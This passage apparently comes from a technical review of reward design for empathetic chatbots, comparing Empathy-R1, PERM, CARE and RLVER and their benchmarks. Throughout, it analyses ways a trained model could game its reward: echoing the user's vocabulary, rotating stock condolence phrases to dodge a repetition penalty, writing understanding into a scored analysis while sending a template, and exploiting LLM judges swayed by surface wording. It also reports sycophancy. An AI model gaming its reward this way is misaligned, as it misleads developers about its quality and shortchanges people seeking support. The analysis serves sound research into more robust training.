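Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy-R1*, made generic comfort an explicit example of what to avoid. Their system answers long Chinese posts from people seeking counselling. Its reward model learns to place a post and a professional counsellor's answer close together in a vector space, and to push three kinds of wrong answer away: answers with a mismatched emotion, generic sentences that are frequent in the corpus, and answers to other posts in the same training batch. For a post $q$, a good answer $a^+$ and a wrong one $a^-$, the loss is

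$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\ \cos(E(q),E(a^-))-\cos(E(q),E(a^+))+m\big)$$

where $E$ turns a text into a vector and $m$ is the required margin. During reinforcement learning, an answer earns 1 if its similarity to the post exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A separate reward of up to 1 depends only on whether the model lays out its reasoning in the prescribed format.

This targets both the link between wording and score and the idea that one wording suits every message. But the formula as printed uses the same function for posts and answers, so an answer that copied the post word for word would have a similarity of exactly 1, the maximum. None of the listed wrong answers resembles a copy. A penalty for moving away from the starting model makes copying unlikely, but reusing the post's vocabulary is a more plausible way to raise the score.

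Twenty members of the public ranked the answers of six models to a sample of 100 posts, with instructions to look for "genuine, non-formulaic support" among other qualities. On the researchers' own dataset, the raters ranked Empathy-R1 first 44.3 per cent of the time and the next model, an untrained Qwen3-8B, 16.3 per cent. That is 2.7 times as often, although Yao and colleagues report nearly four times in their conclusion. On an older dataset, the raters ranked Empathy-R1 first 37.5 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 28.0 per cent. The share of distinct words also rose from 0.318 to 0.375 after training. Yao and colleagues didn't train a version without the generic sentences among the wrong answers, so the effect of including them is unknown.

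### Charging for repetition across conversations

Because a classifier reward has no term for repetition, a developer could subtract a charge that grows with use:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,q(y)$$

where $q(y)$ is the share of recent replies to other seekers that contain the same sentence. This weakens the premise that training will keep making the winning phrase more frequent, because the phrase loses value as it spreads.

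At a $\beta$ of 0.2, the invented example ended with 95 per cent stock replies. With the repetition penalty at $\lambda=1$, training would settle at about 56 per cent stock and 44 per cent specific replies, and human value would rise from 2.09 to 2.89. But if the model has ten equally good ways to say the same thing, such as "so sorry you're going through this" and "how awful to hear that", each incurs only a tenth of the penalty, and stock replies rise back to 93 per cent. MIME already varies its replies in much this way. A measure of similar meaning would catch more variants than exact matching, but it wouldn't catch a response template, whose wording changes with every message.

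The penalty also applies to appropriate uses, such as a conventional condolence to a bereaved person, who doesn't see what the system wrote to anyone else. Repetition within one person's conversations is easier to notice. In *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025), an analysis of users' complaints about chatbots includes repeated similar responses and solutions, which may come across as a lack of genuine empathy. PAL's diversity reward applies within a conversation, but it compares only neighbouring replies.

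### Criteria written for each turn

Another approach still uses a language model to score replies but changes its instructions. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* followed a recipe called PERM, in which a judge gives three scores: one for understanding the user's point of view, one for warm and skilful expression, and one for meeting the user's unspoken need. The reward is the harmonic mean of the three, which stays low when only one score is high. A reply with normalized scores of 1.0 for expression and 0.25 for the other two has the same ordinary average as a reply that scores 0.5 on all three, but its harmonic mean is 0.33 instead of 0.5.

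The judge scores understanding on an analysis that the model writes before the reply, so a model could show understanding there, send a stock reply, and lose credit only on unmet need. The trained model became more empathetic on the paper's tests but no less sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear).

PERM's criteria stay the same throughout a conversation. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that they should change, because a person may want reassurance at first, understanding later and practical help at the end. Their system, CARE, writes a new rubric before each reply. The rubric divides a total weight of 1 among cognitive, affective and proactive empathy (roughly understanding, emotional validation and helping the person move forward) and lists specific criteria under each. The reward is

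$$r=\sum_{d}w_d\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_d|}\sum_{i}s_{d,i}$$

where $w_d$ is the weight of dimension $d$, $\mathcal{C}_d$ is its set of criteria and $s_{d,i}$ is an LLM judge's score on criterion $i$. CARE's definition of affective empathy warns against "exaggerated or formulaic displays of empathy", its definition of cognitive empathy asks for more than restatement, and its definition of proactive empathy excludes generic encouragement.

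A rubric for replies to the message about the surgery might include criteria for recognizing that this isn't the first delay and for helping the seeker prepare for tonight's conversation. Reply A would score poorly on both, however warm it is. The rubric writer works from the conversation before any reply exists, and the same rubric applies to all competing replies, so a reply can't influence its own criteria.

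The design also uses human preferences to account for qualities that people value but the score omits. Huang, Han and colleagues trained the rubric writer, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 1,500 example rubrics and then on 2,800 pairs of replies with a human preference for one of them. On 166 pairs held back for testing, the untrained writer's rubrics gave the preferred reply the higher score 49.3 per cent of the time. Training raised this to 59.4 per cent, bringing the reward closer to human judgment, but the trained writer's rubrics still gave the preferred reply a lower score 29.1 per cent of the time and a tie 11.5 per cent of the time.

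The researchers used CARE's rubrics to replace the reward in two existing methods, MICA and *RLVER* (2025), which reward an agent when a simulated user's mood improves. They then tested the resulting agents on SentientBench, a set of conversations with simulated users. The version built on RLVER scored 91.4, compared with 64.2 when the three dimensions had equal weights and 41.6 when six fixed criteria replaced the ones written for each turn. Criteria tied to the conversation thus mattered more than the weights. No comparison isolates the effect of the warning against formulaic empathy.

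On EQBench3, a test of emotional intelligence that uses role-play, CARE raised the overall score and lowered the score for warmth:

| LLM judge | Measure | Untrained model | MICA | RLVER | CARE with RLVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Overall | 42.5 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 55.9 |
| | Warmth | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Overall | 43.4 | 51.9 | 44.0 | 59.6 |
| | Warmth | 7.1 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
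| GPT-5.5 | Overall | 32.1 | 35.1 | 32.0 | 37.7 |
| | Warmth | 9.7 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 |

The drop from RLVER is small under two of the judges and clear under GPT-5.5. One would expect this from a reward that gives less credit for sympathetic language, and human readers didn't seem to mind. Fifteen people with a background in psychology each read 30 conversations from a pool of 50 and chose the best of three anonymous replies. Excluding 15 ties, they chose CARE 224 times, RLVER 107 times and MICA 104 times. Each choice concerned a single reply, so the readers could not notice a formula that recurred across conversations.

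The changes in tactics are better evidence of whether the replies are formulaic. Replies from MICA's agent were largely paraphrase, whatever the user's emotion, which is the shortcut a swap reward would encourage. With CARE's rubrics, the same method produced more questions, reappraisal, information and encouragement, and the mix varied more with the user's emotion. Huang, Han and colleagues count how often each tactic occurs but don't track its position, so the replies could still have followed a fixed order.

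### Can set wording satisfy an LLM judge?

CARE's rubrics don't help if the model applying them gives credit for familiar phrases. In the Echo-N1 experiments, three commercial language models each recognized less than a third of the hard negatives, which shows that surface wording can mislead such models. That test overstates the weakness because the hard negatives were outputs that a judge of this kind had already misjudged. It also tested judgments of human-likeness, not empathy.

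The same researchers found Gemini 2.5 Pro much better at judging empathy. It chose the better of two replies, and chose it again when their order was reversed, on 88.8 per cent of one test set and 92.0 per cent of another. But it needed a prompt thousands of tokens long, and its performance collapsed when the researchers shortened it. A developer who writes a short prompt to save money during training may get a much weaker judge than the published accuracy suggests.

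*EMPA* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated users have different personalities and needs, includes two tests that are more directly relevant. The first replaced replies with sycophantic or templated ones in 98 cases, and the score for useful progress fell in 81.6 per cent of them, by 4.36 on average. The second kept each reply but reversed the simulated user's priorities, and the score fell in 72.5 per cent of 251 cases. The average drop was 1.22 but the median was only 0.17, so a few large drops account for much of the average.

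These results are better than the EPITOME classifier's results with inserted phrases. But the metric gives credit only for progress in the direction the simulated person needs, so reversing the priorities can lower the score even if the judge interprets the reply the same way. The templated replies were also deliberately bad replacements. Even so, nearly a fifth of them did not lower the score, and training searches for such exceptions.

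Scores for the same system can also vary widely between judges. On EMPA's overall index, CARE with RLVER scored 95.8 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 83.5 under Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38.4 under GPT-5.5. Its training reward came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which belongs to the same family as the judge that gave the highest score. CARE still beat the other trained systems under every judge, so its whole gain is unlikely to have come from fitting one judge's scoring.

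### A benchmark that penalizes formulaic comfort

S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Break RLVER?*, tested whether RLVER's agents can handle uncooperative users. Their Adversarial Empathy Benchmark has six kinds of difficult conversation, with users who gaslight the agent, escalate or demand unconditional validation. Its scoring penalizes formulaic replies. They ran 480 dialogues across two RLVER models and two untrained Qwen models, each with and without a reasoning step before the reply.

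The strongest RLVER agent scored 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. It also detected users' hidden intentions 47 per cent more often. If training had taught it only to repeat soothing phrases, a benchmark with this penalty should have exposed that. The researchers also measured how well each model tracked the user's emotional state, separately from how much it improved that state. The trained agent's tracking was not significantly different from that of an untrained model of the same size with a reasoning step ($p=0.650$). It had learned to make simulated users feel better without measurably improving at tracking their feelings. The researchers caution that this result concerns observable behaviour within one family of simulators, not internal understanding.

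The advantage may not extend far beyond that family. In the CARE experiments, RLVER's agent scored lower on EMPA than the untrained model, with 14.7 against 16.0 under Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 against 23.0 under GPT-5.5.

Training with a more demanding simulated user doesn't automatically help either. *RLVER* also describes one who reveals less about their emotions and needs. Agents trained with that user scored 66.4 on SentientBench, against 79.2 for agents trained with the ordinary one, and they did worse even when the benchmark used the harder user. Training with the harder user improved insight and empathic depth, but it gave the agents little explicit feedback to learn from.
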